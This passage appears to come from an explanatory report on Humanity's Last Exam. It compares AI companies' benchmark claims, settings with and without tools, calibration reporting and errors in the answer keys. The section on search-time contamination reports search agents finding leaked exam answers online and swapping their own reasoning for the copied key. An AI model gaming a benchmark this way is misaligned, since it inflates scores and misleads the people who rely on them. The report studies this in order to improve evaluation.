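| August 7 | GPT-5 | 24.8 | 35.2 | Developers' table; not a headline result |
| August 7 | GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 42.0 | Not a headline result |
| September 29 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.7 | 28.4 | System card |
| November 6 | Kimi K2 Thinking | – | 44.9 (text only) | Model's download page |
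| November 18 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 45.8 | Launch post; first row of the table |
| November 18 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 41.0 | – | Launch post |
| November 24 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 43.2 | System card |
| December 1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | 40.8 (text only) | Technical report |
| December 11 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34.5 | 45.5 | Appendix |
| December 11 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.6 | 50.0 | Appendix |

Two of the no-tools scores come from outside the developers' documents. Fortune (2025) reported GPT-5 Pro's score, and Google published Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

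OpenAI gave HLE less prominence in the August launch of its flagship model, GPT-5, than in two earlier launches that year. HLE was the first benchmark in its posts on deep research in February and ChatGPT agent in July, and both products had set a record. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) highlights results in mathematics, coding, image understanding and health. Its text mentions HLE only in a footnote, which explains that some earlier scores came from an older version of the exam. The no-tools score is in a detailed table near the end of a companion post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) still noted on launch day that GPT-5 Pro's 42% with tools was just behind Grok 4 Heavy.

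In December, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) opened with a table of ten benchmark results and left HLE for the appendix. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the model in that table, scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro on HLE both with and without tools. OpenAI may have preferred to open with tests on which it led, but that can't be the only reason, because it also left GPT-5.2 Pro's 50.0%, the highest score in the table above, in the appendix. The post was aimed at people who use AI at work, and its first benchmark was GDPval, which compares a model's output with that of professionals in 44 occupations.

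Anthropic was slower to use HLE in its announcements. On Zoom's list, the scores for both 2025 Anthropic models come from system cards, documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks. In the card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic placed HLE after twelve sections on other tests, most of them about coding, web search and office work. The first Anthropic launch post the list links to is for Opus 4.6, in February 2026.

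Google's launch table for Gemini 3 Pro included an HLE score for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic had left the exam out of its own announcement. Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.7%, the lowest of the four models in the table.

Moonshot and DeepSeek, which release models that anyone can download, reported results on the text-only subset, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others in the table. Zoom's system scored 2.2 points higher on the text-only subset than on the full set.

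### The launch of Grok 4

Grok 4's launch gave the exam more prominence than any other launch that year. Elon Musk and several xAI researchers presented the model in an hour-long livestream on the night of July 9. Musk said it surpassed advanced graduate students in every subject, and xAI cited the model's HLE results as support, according to The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI’s new AI model*. Musk already had ties to the exam through Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI.

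The launch post, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), has a section titled "Humanity's Last Exam" right after the introduction and a description of the model's training. Six other benchmarks, including GPQA, share a set of charts near the end. The HLE section has two charts. One compares scores on the full exam with Python and internet access. The other shows accuracy on the text-only subset rising as xAI used more computing power, first without tools, then with them, and then with extra computation while the model answers.

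The second chart was useful to engineers as well as marketers. xAI had used more than ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as before, on a cluster of 200,000 chips. It had also expanded its training problems, whose answers must be checkable by computer, from mainly mathematics and coding to many more subjects. HLE has checkable answers in over a hundred subjects, so it was a natural test of whether the extra training had worked. This doesn't establish whether xAI or its competitors trained specifically for the exam.

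Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them. The 44.4% score came from Grok 4 Heavy, which has several agents work on the same problem in parallel. Heavy cost $300 a month, ten times the price of the standard version. In xAI's comparison, the closest competitors with tools were Gemini 2.5 Pro at 26.9% and OpenAI's o3 at 24.9%, which put standard Grok 4 with tools 11.7 points ahead of Gemini.

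The launch post also describes Heavy as the first model to score 50% on HLE, without qualification. Further down, it gives the exact score as 50.7% on the text-only subset. On the full exam, Heavy scored below 45%.

The gap between Heavy's two scores is surprisingly large. Its 50.7% on the 2,158 text questions is about 1,094 correct answers, and its 44.4% on all 2,500 questions is 1,110. If xAI ran both tests the same way, Heavy got only about 16 (5%) of the 342 image questions right. It may have been that weak with images. Alex Olteanu, a data science editor who tested Grok 4, told Scientific American that it had "weak multimodal abilities", meaning that it was poor at handling material other than text. The two tests may also have differed in a way xAI did not describe.

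xAI ran the HLE tests itself. Scientific American noted that the results had not appeared on the exam's leaderboard, and that it was unclear whether xAI had submitted them. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, users put the chance that Grok 4 would debut on the leaderboard at 45% or more within a month at 1%. That was a safe bet, since xAI itself claimed only 44.4% and the leaderboard mainly tests models without tools.

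The ARC Prize Foundation confirmed Grok 4's results on another benchmark in the same launch, the foundation's own ARC-AGI puzzles. It tested the model on questions that xAI had never had access to, then approved the slide with the results. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, also ranked Grok 4 first in its overall index, slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results make it more believable that Grok 4 was among the best models of July 2025, but they don't confirm its HLE scores.

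News coverage largely repeated xAI's claims. In *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), Axios reported xAI's claim to the top HLE score and said AI companies were racing to meet investors' "wild expectations".

Eight days later, OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent and claimed a new record of 41.6% for "pass@1", or one attempt at each question. This was below Heavy's score but above the standard Grok 4's 38.6%, the previous best with one attempt. When OpenAI had the agent make up to eight attempts at each question and kept the answer in which it reported the most confidence, the agent scored 44.4%, the same as Heavy.

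### Why the exam suited a launch

HLE had more room for improvement than most of the tests listed beside it. Google DeepMind's launch table compares Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

| Benchmark (no tools) | Lowest of the four (%) | Highest of the four (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.7 | 37.5 | 23.8 |
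| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.4 | 91.9 | 8.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.0 | 95.0 | 8.0 |
| MMMLU (a multilingual version of MMLU) | 89.1 | 91.8 | 2.7 |

The HLE row makes it obvious that Google claimed a large advance. Gemini 3 Pro also came first on MMMLU, but that row is much less impressive. Even after a record, HLE scores still had plenty of room to rise. On AIME 2025, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 100% a month later, which no later model could beat.

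Running the exam is also cheap. If a model writes an average of 16,000 tokens per question, the exam takes 40 million tokens. At GPT-5.2's launch price of $14 per million, that comes to $560, plus a little for the questions and for the model that marks the replies. Letting the model search the web or make several attempts costs more, but a team can still afford to repeat the test throughout a model's development. GDPval is harder to repeat because OpenAI has human experts judge the results.

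Anyone can download the HLE questions, so a company can test a model and publish its score without permission. But models may have been trained on the questions, and nobody outside the company has to confirm the score. FrontierMath, by contrast, is mostly private. In a footnote to the ChatGPT agent post, OpenAI disclosed that it had exclusive access to 237 of the 290 private questions in the part it used, and that Epoch AI had graded the answers.

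Because HLE covers so many subjects, companies could present a single percentage as a measure of a very broad ability. Google labeled the HLE row "Academic reasoning". In the launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025), Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind cited the model's scores on HLE (37.5%) and GPQA as demonstrations of "PhD-level reasoning". The model got more than six in ten HLE questions wrong, though no single PhD holder could cover all the exam's fields either.

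Journalists went further, with SiliconANGLE describing HLE as a test of "general intelligence across disciplines". The Independent's *New Google AI posts top marks in ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (2025) said it was designed to identify artificial superintelligence. The exam's builders had written that a high score would not show that a model had reached even artificial general intelligence, a lower bar than superintelligence.

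The name probably encouraged such readings, and the Independent and Scientific American both used it in headlines. Gemini 3 Pro's 91.9% on GPQA Diamond was also a top score, but "GPQA Diamond" means nothing to most readers. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini 3 model arrives in AI Mode* described HLE as one of a couple of benchmarks Google was highlighting and one of the toughest tests available.

### Separate scores with and without tools

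By late 2025, tools added much more to HLE scores than they had in April, when o3 gained 4.58 points from them. Gemini 3 Pro gained 8.3 points, GPT-5 10.4, Grok 4 13.2 and GPT-5.1 17.0. Companies were training models to use tools and letting them work longer, and their test settings differed, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from better use of tools.

Because the gains from tools varied so much, the leading model could depend on whether tools were allowed. In December, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 Pro by 37.5% to 36.6% without tools, but trailed it by 45.8% to 50.0% with them. Only the difference with tools is larger than sampling error.

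The choice also affected how large a lead or an improvement looked. Google's table showed Gemini 3 Pro 11 points ahead of GPT-5.1 without tools, but the competitors' cells were blank in the row with tools. In OpenAI's December post, GPT-5.1 scored 42.7% with tools, 3.1 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. The same post showed GPT-5.2 Thinking 8.8 points ahead of GPT-5.1 without tools, but only 2.8 points ahead with them.

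Even reporters who compared only no-tools scores disagreed about how much Gemini 3 Pro had improved on the previous record. Engadget wrote that it had beaten the previous leader, Grok 4, by 12.1 points. Fortune named GPT-5 Pro as the previous leader, with 31.64%, which makes the improvement about 6 points. Fortune's comparison is better because GPT-5 Pro had scored higher than Grok 4. Google's own table included neither model.

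### No calibration error in the launch tables

The exam's builders treated calibration error as a main result. Phan and colleagues list it beside accuracy for every model they tested.

The launch tables for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 have no calibration error for HLE, and the launch posts on Grok 4 and ChatGPT agent don't mention one either. The companies could have added it with little extra work, because models already give their confidence in each answer under the exam's standard instructions.

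OpenAI must have had some of this information, since it used ChatGPT agent's confidence to choose among the eight attempts. If that confidence had been unrelated to whether an answer was right, choosing by it would have been no better than choosing at random, and the score would have stayed near 41.6%. The score rose by 2.8 points, or 70 questions, so the confidence was at least somewhat informative. But the gain alone can't show how well calibrated the agent was. For example, a model that reports 95% confidence in its right answers and 90% in its wrong ones would be very useful for choosing among attempts but still badly overconfident.

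OpenAI did report on hallucination in other ways. Its developer post on GPT-5 gave error rates on sets of open-ended factual questions. On one of them, FActScore, 2.8% of GPT-5's claims were wrong, compared with 23.5% of o3's. These tests address some of the same concerns as calibration error, but they don't measure whether a model reports low confidence on HLE questions it can't answer.

Calibration error is also harder to advertise than accuracy, because lower is better and the number needs explaining. This may be why accuracy was the only HLE result to become standard.

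### Zoom's record

A company could claim an HLE record without training a leading model. On December 10, Zoom's chief technology officer, Xuedong Huang, reported in *Zoom AI sets new state-of-the-art benchmark on Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that Zoom had scored 48.1%, compared with 45.8% for Gemini 3 Pro with tools. The next day, OpenAI announced a score of 50.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro. On December 29, Huang reported a score of 53.0% for Zoom in a second post, *Zoom AI* (2025).

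Zoom's system combined other companies' models. It used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro for the first score, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro for the second. According to Huang, the models propose answers, challenge one another's reasoning and refine it, and a verification step then selects the best solution. Zoom calls this approach "federated AI".

A hypothetical example shows how such a system can beat the models it is made of. Suppose two models each get 46% of the questions right. Both are right on 36%, and each is right on another 10% that the other gets wrong. Choosing between their answers at random would still give 46%. If the verification step picks the right answer 85% of the time when only one model has it, the system gets 36% plus 17%, or 53%. Perfect verification would give 56%, and a higher score would require the models to find answers together that neither had found alone.

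The quality of the underlying models matters just as much. Zoom's score rose by 4.9 points in 19 days, and the change Huang described was the switch from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, so some of the improvement came from OpenAI's newer model.

Zoom's lead was less secure than the company suggested in its posts. The 2.3-point difference in the first post is within sampling error for two independent scores. The 3-point lead over GPT-5.2 Pro is just outside it, but would not count as a lead under the stricter rule on the exam's leaderboard. Zoom cites that leaderboard's focus on scores without tools as one reason for setting up its own list.

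Huang wrote that the first result had "immediate implications" for Zoom's users, including more accurate meeting summaries. HLE doesn't test summarizing a meeting, which requires working out what people said and agreed on. A system that is better at Biblical Hebrew or graph theory may be no better at that. According to a note in the second post, the scores come from ongoing research, and Zoom may still be testing some of the models for use in its products. Huang also wrote in that post that Zoom was still working on the system's response time, which matters in meetings.

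The score still brought Zoom attention that usually goes to much larger AI developers. Three weeks later, the trade publication UC Today ran the headline *Zoom Claims AI Crown with Benchmark Victory Over OpenAI and Google* (2026). Another smaller company on the exam's list, DeepWriter, used the exam the same way. In November, it reported 50.9% on the text-only subset, slightly more than Grok 4 Heavy.

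### The 50% forecast

The exam's builders wrote at its release that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Zoom's system, using tools, did so two days before the year ended. It scored 53.0% on the full exam, with a margin of error of about two points, so even the low end of that range is above 50%.

The other candidates are weaker. GPT-5.2 Pro's 50.0% only equals the threshold, unless it was rounded down from a score with one more correct answer. Grok 4 Heavy, DeepWriter and a "Heavy" version of Kimi K2 Thinking (51.0%) passed 50% only on the text-only subset. The forecast was about "models", and Zoom's system combined two, so a strict reader could argue that no single model had met the forecast on the full exam, even with tools.

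The forecast did not come true for models without tools. Their highest score in the year's launches was 41.0%, from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. No-tools scores are arguably the fairer comparison, because the benchmark's builders tested every model in their paper without tools and did not mention tools in the forecast. But they had only called 50% plausible, and the best no-tools score rose about fivefold in a year, from the 8% range to 41%.

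Frank Downing of ARK Invest had made a bolder forecast in February, that models could saturate the exam within 12 months. At the end of December, the best system still got 47% of the questions wrong.

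## Why published scores are often not comparable

A single model can have several accurate HLE scores. Moonshot AI's download page for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model released in November 2025, lists four, ranging from 23.9% to 51.3%.

| Settings (text-only subset) | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No tools | 23.9 |
| Tools, no access to Hugging Face | 44.9 |
| Tools, no access to Hugging Face, eight parallel runs combined | 51.0 |
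| Tools, with access to Hugging Face | 51.3 |

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, hosts copies of HLE with the answers. Moonshot chose 44.9% as Kimi K2 Thinking's main HLE score. The main text of its launch post, *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, reports this score without mentioning that it covers only the text questions.

### The effect of each setting

Tools added 21 points to K2 Thinking's score, compared with 4.58 points for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. "With tools" can also refer to very different setups. Moonshot let its model search, browse and run code for up to 120 steps per question, with up to 48,000 tokens of reasoning at each step, for a theoretical maximum of 5.76 million tokens per question. The chat version on Moonshot's website uses fewer tools and steps, so Moonshot warns that users may not be able to reproduce the scores there.

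Combining eight parallel runs added another 6.1 points. Moonshot compares the resulting 51.0% with 42.0% for GPT-5 Pro, but OpenAI measured that 42.0% on the full exam, while Moonshot used only the text questions. In Moonshot's test, the ordinary GPT-5 scored 41.7% on the text questions, so GPT-5 Pro would probably have scored well above 42.0% on them.

Scores are usually a little higher on the text-only subset. On Zoom's list, Moonshot's later model Kimi K2.6 has 55.5% on the text questions and 54.0% on the full exam. If both scores come from the same settings, they also reveal how the model did on the 342 image questions:

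$$\text{image score} = \frac{2500 \times \text{full score} - 2158 \times \text{text score}}{342}$$

For K2.6, this gives about 152 correct answers, or 44%. For GPT-5 with tools, it gives an impossible result: OpenAI's 35.2% on the full exam is 880 correct answers, but Moonshot's 41.7% on the text questions alone is 900. The two companies' tests must therefore have differed.

Two no-tools scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fail the same check. Google's 13.7% on the full exam is about 342 correct answers, while Moonshot's 19.8% on the text questions alone is about 427. Moonshot tested the model in thinking mode under the same conditions as K2 Thinking, which could use up to 96,000 reasoning tokens per question. A lower limit in Google's test would explain the gap, though other differences might too.

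The amount of reasoning affects some models' scores less than others'. o3-mini gained 2.5 points when OpenAI raised its effort setting from medium to high. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 58.7% on its "Xhigh" setting and 59.1% on "Max", a difference of 0.4 points.

The judge's effect is harder to quantify because Scale Labs does not estimate how many verdicts a different judge model or prompt would change. If a more lenient judge accepted 25 more of a model's replies, the score on the full exam would rise by one point. Moonshot avoided this problem by using the official judge, o3-mini, with the official prompts.

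Finally, some testers use their own selection of questions. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch scored 24.8% on 149 medical questions from HLE. Alibaba had reported 32.9% on the text-only subset. With 149 questions, the margin of error is about seven points either way, and medical questions may be harder or easier for this agent than the rest. Zoom leaves such scores off its list. The same caution applies to scores on HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

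### Grok 4 Heavy's two scores

Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% on the full exam and 50.7% on the text-only subset. If both runs used the same setup, it answered only about 5% of the image questions correctly. For comparison, Moonshot reports that xAI cited 41.0% on the text questions for the standard Grok 4 at launch.

| Model (with tools) | Right on full exam | Right on text questions | Implied right on image questions |
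|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 965 (38.6%) | 885 (41.0%) | 80 (23%) |
| Grok 4 Heavy | 1,110 (44.4%) | 1,094 (50.7%) | 16 (5%) |

xAI's explanation for the lower full-exam score was that the model was bad at understanding images. In Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), a transcript of the launch livestream, a presenter attributes "a little dip" to this weakness, and Musk calls Grok "partially blind".

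This can explain why both models did worse on the full exam, but not why Heavy did so much worse than the standard model on images. Heavy's agents compare their work, so it should be at least about as good with images as a single agent. If Heavy had answered 80 image questions correctly, as the standard model did, its score on the full exam would have been 47.0%. Rounding can account for only two or three answers of the 64-answer gap.

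The two runs therefore probably used different settings. The presenter said that the model passed 50% on the text questions as xAI increased the computation used to answer them. The 50.7% may be the highest score xAI reached this way, with more agents than it used for the full exam. xAI did not give the number of agents for either run, so this is a guess.

The tool setting also caused confusion. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* describes Grok 4 Heavy's 44.4% as a score without tools, although xAI labeled its chart "with Python and Internet tools".

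### Finding the answers online

An agent that can search the web may find an HLE question and its answer online instead of working the answer out. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes this from contamination in training because it can happen even if the model is older than the benchmark.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI measured how often search-time contamination occurred with three of Perplexity's search agents (*Search-Time Data Contamination*, 2025). They gave the agents every HLE question in May and June 2025 and logged every source the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if a source's web address contained both "huggingface" and "hle".

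| Agent | Usable replies | Contaminated questions | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 2,500 | 84 | 3.36 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 2,497 | 86 | 3.44 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 2,379 | 80 | 3.36 |

In one log, Sonar Deep Research compared its own wrong answer with the one in a copy of the exam and chose the copy's answer. Its accuracy was about 20 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the others. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which confirmed that the agents had benefited from the copies.

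The effect on the total score was small. Even if the 15% is in percentage points, it amounts to about 13 of Sonar Pro's 84 contaminated questions, or half a point on the full exam. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues suspected that several of these companies' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

A few months later, K2 Thinking gained far more from access to Hugging Face. It scored 51.3% with access and 44.9% with the site blocked, a difference of 6.4 points, or about 138 text questions. The model could take up to 120 steps per question, which gave it many more chances to find a copy of the questions. Some of the gain may have come from legitimate material on the site, but Moonshot said it blocked the site because of possible leakage.

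Han and colleagues also tested how much other websites contributed. They compared the agents' normal scores with their scores without search, with Hugging Face blocked, with only Hugging Face available, and with only pages from before the exam's release. Search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's HLE score, and blocking Hugging Face lowered it only modestly, so most of the benefit of search came from other websites.

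Much of the benefit from search was legitimate, because the agents still did far better with only older pages than with no search. But they did worse than with the whole web, especially Sonar Deep Research, so pages published after the exam's release had evidently helped. Some of those pages may have contained questions and answers from the exam. The evidence is imperfect because Perplexity's date filter depends on information that some pages lack, and because newer pages can also contain useful research unrelated to HLE.

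Wang and colleagues later checked what the agent had found. A web address that mentions a benchmark is only weak evidence of contamination, so they separated three kinds of leak: search results that point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. They used string matching to detect the question and another AI model to judge whether a page revealed the answer.

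Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi DeepResearch on 149 HLE questions. In 72 cases, its search results pointed to a benchmark or a likely source of test questions, but it found the answer in only three, all of which it got right. They report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, which appears to be the difference between the agent's overall accuracy (24.8%) and its accuracy on the 77 questions without any leak (20.8%). This probably overstates the effect on HLE. Without the three questions whose answers it found, the agent would have scored 34 out of 146, or 23.3%, only 1.5 points lower.

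### Why blocking one site is not enough

Many companies now say that they filter what their agents can find. Zoom marks an entry on its list if the developer has mentioned some form of filtering for that agent or an earlier version. In July 2026, 29 of the 39 entries for the full exam had this mark, including all those from Anthropic, Google, Meta and Moonshot. xAI's two entries and DeepSeek's did not have it, though a developer may filter without mentioning it.

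The mark covers defenses of very different strength. In its note on K2 Thinking, Moonshot mentions only that it blocked Hugging Face. OpenAI counted o3 attempts as failures if they seemed to rely on a leaked answer. This works even for sites that nobody thought to block, but only if the checker recognizes the leak.

A list of blocked sites is always incomplete because people can copy the questions anywhere. Wang and colleagues found HLE leaks in papers about language models, in forum discussions, and on sites that host datasets. In a test on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, their agent found an answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and dropped its own reasoning.

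The exam's builders took precautions against copying. People have to request access to the official dataset on Hugging Face, and the dataset includes a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps AI developers find the data and exclude it from training. Someone with access can still upload an open copy, and Han and colleagues found copies with the canary string removed. They asked for several copies to be taken down or restricted, which may have made their results harder to reproduce.

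They recommend several layers of defense, including search filters, automatic checks for the questions' text, and reviews of the agent's logs by people or other models. They also want companies to publish their filters and, where possible, the logs. Wang and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same closed collection of documents to search. This would make scores easier to compare, but the benchmark would no longer test how well an agent handles the open web.

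### Company scores and independent tests

Some of the largest gaps between company scores and independent ones come from differences in settings. *Grok 4 Various Things*, a commentary on the launch, contrasts the 44% that xAI claimed with the 24% that Artificial Analysis measured. The 44% was for Grok 4 Heavy with tools. xAI's score for the standard model without tools was 25.4%, about a point higher than the independent result.

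The table below compares company scores with independent test results for four models. The with-tools scores are from Zoom's list. Google's no-tools score for Gemini 3.1 Pro is from the AI directory There's An AI For That, and the three Scale Labs scores are from a copy of Wikipedia's article on the exam.

| Model | Company, with tools (%) | Company, no tools (%) | Independent, no tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
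| Grok 4 | 38.6 | 25.4 | 24 (Artificial Analysis) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.4 | 44.4 | 45.9 (Scale Labs) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1 | – | 34.4 (Scale Labs) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.2 | – | 24.4 (Scale Labs) |

For the two models with company scores in both settings, the companies' no-tools scores are within 1.5 points of the independent results, and Google's is the lower of the two. Differences of this size can come from randomness in a model's answers or from the judge. But OpenAI's and Scale AI's scores for o4-mini were almost four points apart.

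Tools probably account for most of the 26-point gap between Moonshot's and Scale Labs' scores for Kimi K2.5, since they added 21 points to K2 Thinking's score. The two scores also seem to cover different questions. Moonshot's 50.2% is for the full exam, but Scale Labs almost certainly used the text-only subset, because it reports a margin of error of 1.81 points. The usual formula gives 1.81 for the subset's 2,158 questions and 1.68 for all 2,500. In early 2025, Scale Labs had a separate leaderboard for text-only scores, *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025).

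With-tools scores are much harder to verify, because the main independent HLE results are for models without tools. Moonshot tested some competitors' models with tools, and Grok 4 scored 38.6% on the text questions, 2.4 points less than xAI had reported. Moonshot blocked Hugging Face, which may have contributed to the difference, but its search tools and step limits may have contributed too. A company benefits when its rivals score low, although Moonshot's result for GPT-5 was not at all harsh.

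### Before comparing two scores

There's An AI For That ranks Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 first with 54.0%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 46.9%, but this compares Kimi's score with tools to Opus's score without them. Anthropic reported 54.7% for Opus 4.7 with tools, which is 0.7 points higher than Kimi's score and well within sampling error.

Tool use can change a score by more than 20 points, so it is the first thing to check when comparing two scores. The next things to check are whether both scores cover the same questions and whether either combines several attempts. For with-tools scores, it also matters which websites the tester blocked and whether anyone checked the logs for leaked answers. The exact model version, reasoning setting and judge can matter too, especially when the scores are close.

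The K2.6 and Opus 4.7 scores pass the first two checks, since both are with tools and on the full exam. But each company chose its own search tools, limits and filters, so even a lead of two or three points would be weak evidence that one model was better than the other.

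## Wrong answers in the exam and the revised versions

When an answer in HLE's key is wrong, models that answer the question correctly are marked wrong. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI agents for scientific research, reported in July 2025 that nearly three in ten of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading. The exam's builders had finalized the public question set three months earlier.

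### The FutureHouse audit

*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that need no image. Its literature-search agent, Crow, looked for published evidence on the official answers, and independent specialists helped with the checking. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. FutureHouse called the other 20% or so "nuanced" because the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at about 29%.

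By the usual formula, the 29% estimate from 321 questions has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, or more if the specialists reviewed only some of the questions. That margin doesn't include uncertainty from the method. An official answer can conflict with a paper because the paper is out of date or covers a broader case than the question. The audit also showcased FutureHouse's own agent, although the specialists' review made the results less dependent on the agent's reading of the literature.

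It can be hard to judge whether an official answer is wrong. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer is oganesson. Metacelsus, a Hacker News commenter, cited it in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* as a sign that the authors had chosen "gotchas" over depth.

The intended answer is oganesson, the seventh noble gas. Most people who know the noble gases, the last column of the periodic table, would list only six, from helium to radon. Radon is the rarest of those because it decays within days. Physicists in Dubna, Russia, first made oganesson in 2002, and a few atoms of it amount to far less than all the radon in the world's rocks and air.

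One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the expected answer is oganesson. But an oganesson atom lasts about a thousandth of a second. For almost all of 2002 there was none on Earth, so a solver could reasonably leave it out. It is also a noble gas only by its position in the periodic table, since calculations suggest that it would be a solid at room temperature. The answer "radon" follows from a sensible reading of the question but gets no credit. Searching the literature would not settle the dispute, which is about the word "gas" and whether something absent counts as rare.

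### The builders' own checks

Phan and colleagues describe how they checked the answers in an appendix to the exam paper. Before the release, they recruited students from leading US universities to solve 200 questions in full. Organizers, question writers and auditors then discussed the flagged errors until they agreed. The team removed or revised other questions with similar problems and repeated the audit on 200 new questions. In their final estimate, experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public set. For a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

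After FutureHouse's audit, the builders organized another review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts per question, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%, when one expert's objection was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts have to object.

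The builders prefer several reviewers because one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the official answer and that the others had missed. They point out that some questions draw on contributors' hands-on research, which a literature search may not confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the given options, but outside reviewers had looked for sources for an open-ended answer. The builders also argue that experts disagree about as often on other benchmarks of this difficulty.

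These are fair objections to FutureHouse's figure, but they don't make the answer keys more trustworthy. If an answer depends on one person's unpublished experiment, hardly anyone else can check it. The people who wrote the questions also had a stake in the discussions of flagged errors, since an accepted question could bring them prize money and co-authorship.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar error rate in physics. It describes a close review of 99 text-only questions with exact answers that took several steps of reasoning. The official answer was wrong or made no physical sense in 16 of them (16%, with a margin of error of about seven points). The researchers later dropped 11 questions from their main set of 90, some because they were ill-posed or contradicted themselves. Three were set in imaginary universes whose rules were too loose to determine a single answer.

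The various figures can all be roughly right. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam. If 29% of the answer keys there were wrong and 15.4% were wrong overall, the rate in the other subjects would be about 12%. The builders' 15.4% is the most useful estimate for the exam as a whole, because it comes from a sample of all subjects and from people who solved the questions. But it measures disagreement, so some of the disputed answers may be correct.

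### How the filter concentrates wrong keys

Ríos traces the errors to the builders' decision to keep only questions that leading models had failed. If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that works out the right answer is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. The human reviewers might have caught the error later, but they did not have to verify a solution fully if this would take more than five minutes.

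Suppose people submit 10,000 questions, and 5% of them, or 500, have wrong answer keys. The models fail 98% of those 500, because they can match a wrong key only by luck or by making the same mistake as the author, so 490 remain after filtering. The share of wrong keys among all the remaining questions depends on how well the models do on the 9,500 sound ones.

| Sound questions the models fail | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Wrong keys as a share of the kept questions |
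|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 490 | 9% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 490 | 21% |
| 10% | 950 | 490 | 34% |

The authors made the same number of mistakes in every row. The better the models are at answering sound questions, the fewer of those get through, and the larger the share of wrong keys becomes. In general, if a share $e$ of the submissions have wrong keys, and the models fail a share $w$ of those and a share $s$ of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

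$$e' = \frac{e\,w}{e\,w + (1-e)\,s}$$

The denominator is the share of all submissions that pass. For HLE, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed, or 18.6%. With $w$ at 98%, wrong keys in only 2.9% of attempts would produce an error rate of 15.4% after filtering, and wrong keys in 5.5% would produce a rate of 29%. Careful people writing about the hardest parts of their fields could plausibly make mistakes that often.

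The calculation is rough, because an attempt isn't the same as a question. The reviewers also rejected most of the 13,000, and if they caught some of the wrong answer keys, the original rate must have been higher than this estimate.

The models' replies could also have helped find the errors. When several leading models independently agree on an answer that differs from the key, someone should check the key. Under the difficulty filter, this pattern counted as evidence that the question was hard.

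### The noise ceiling

If a share $e$ of the answer keys are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly will score only $1-e$, a limit called the noise ceiling. A model that scores $S$ without matching any wrong keys has correctly answered a share $S/(1-e)$ of the questions whose keys are right.

| Wrong keys | Noise ceiling | Accuracy on sound questions at a score of 50% | At 60% | At 65% |
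|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| 15.4% | 84.6% | 59.1% | 70.9% | 76.8% |
| 18% | 82% | 61.0% | 73.2% | 79.3% |
| 29% | 71% | 70.4% | 84.5% | 91.5% |

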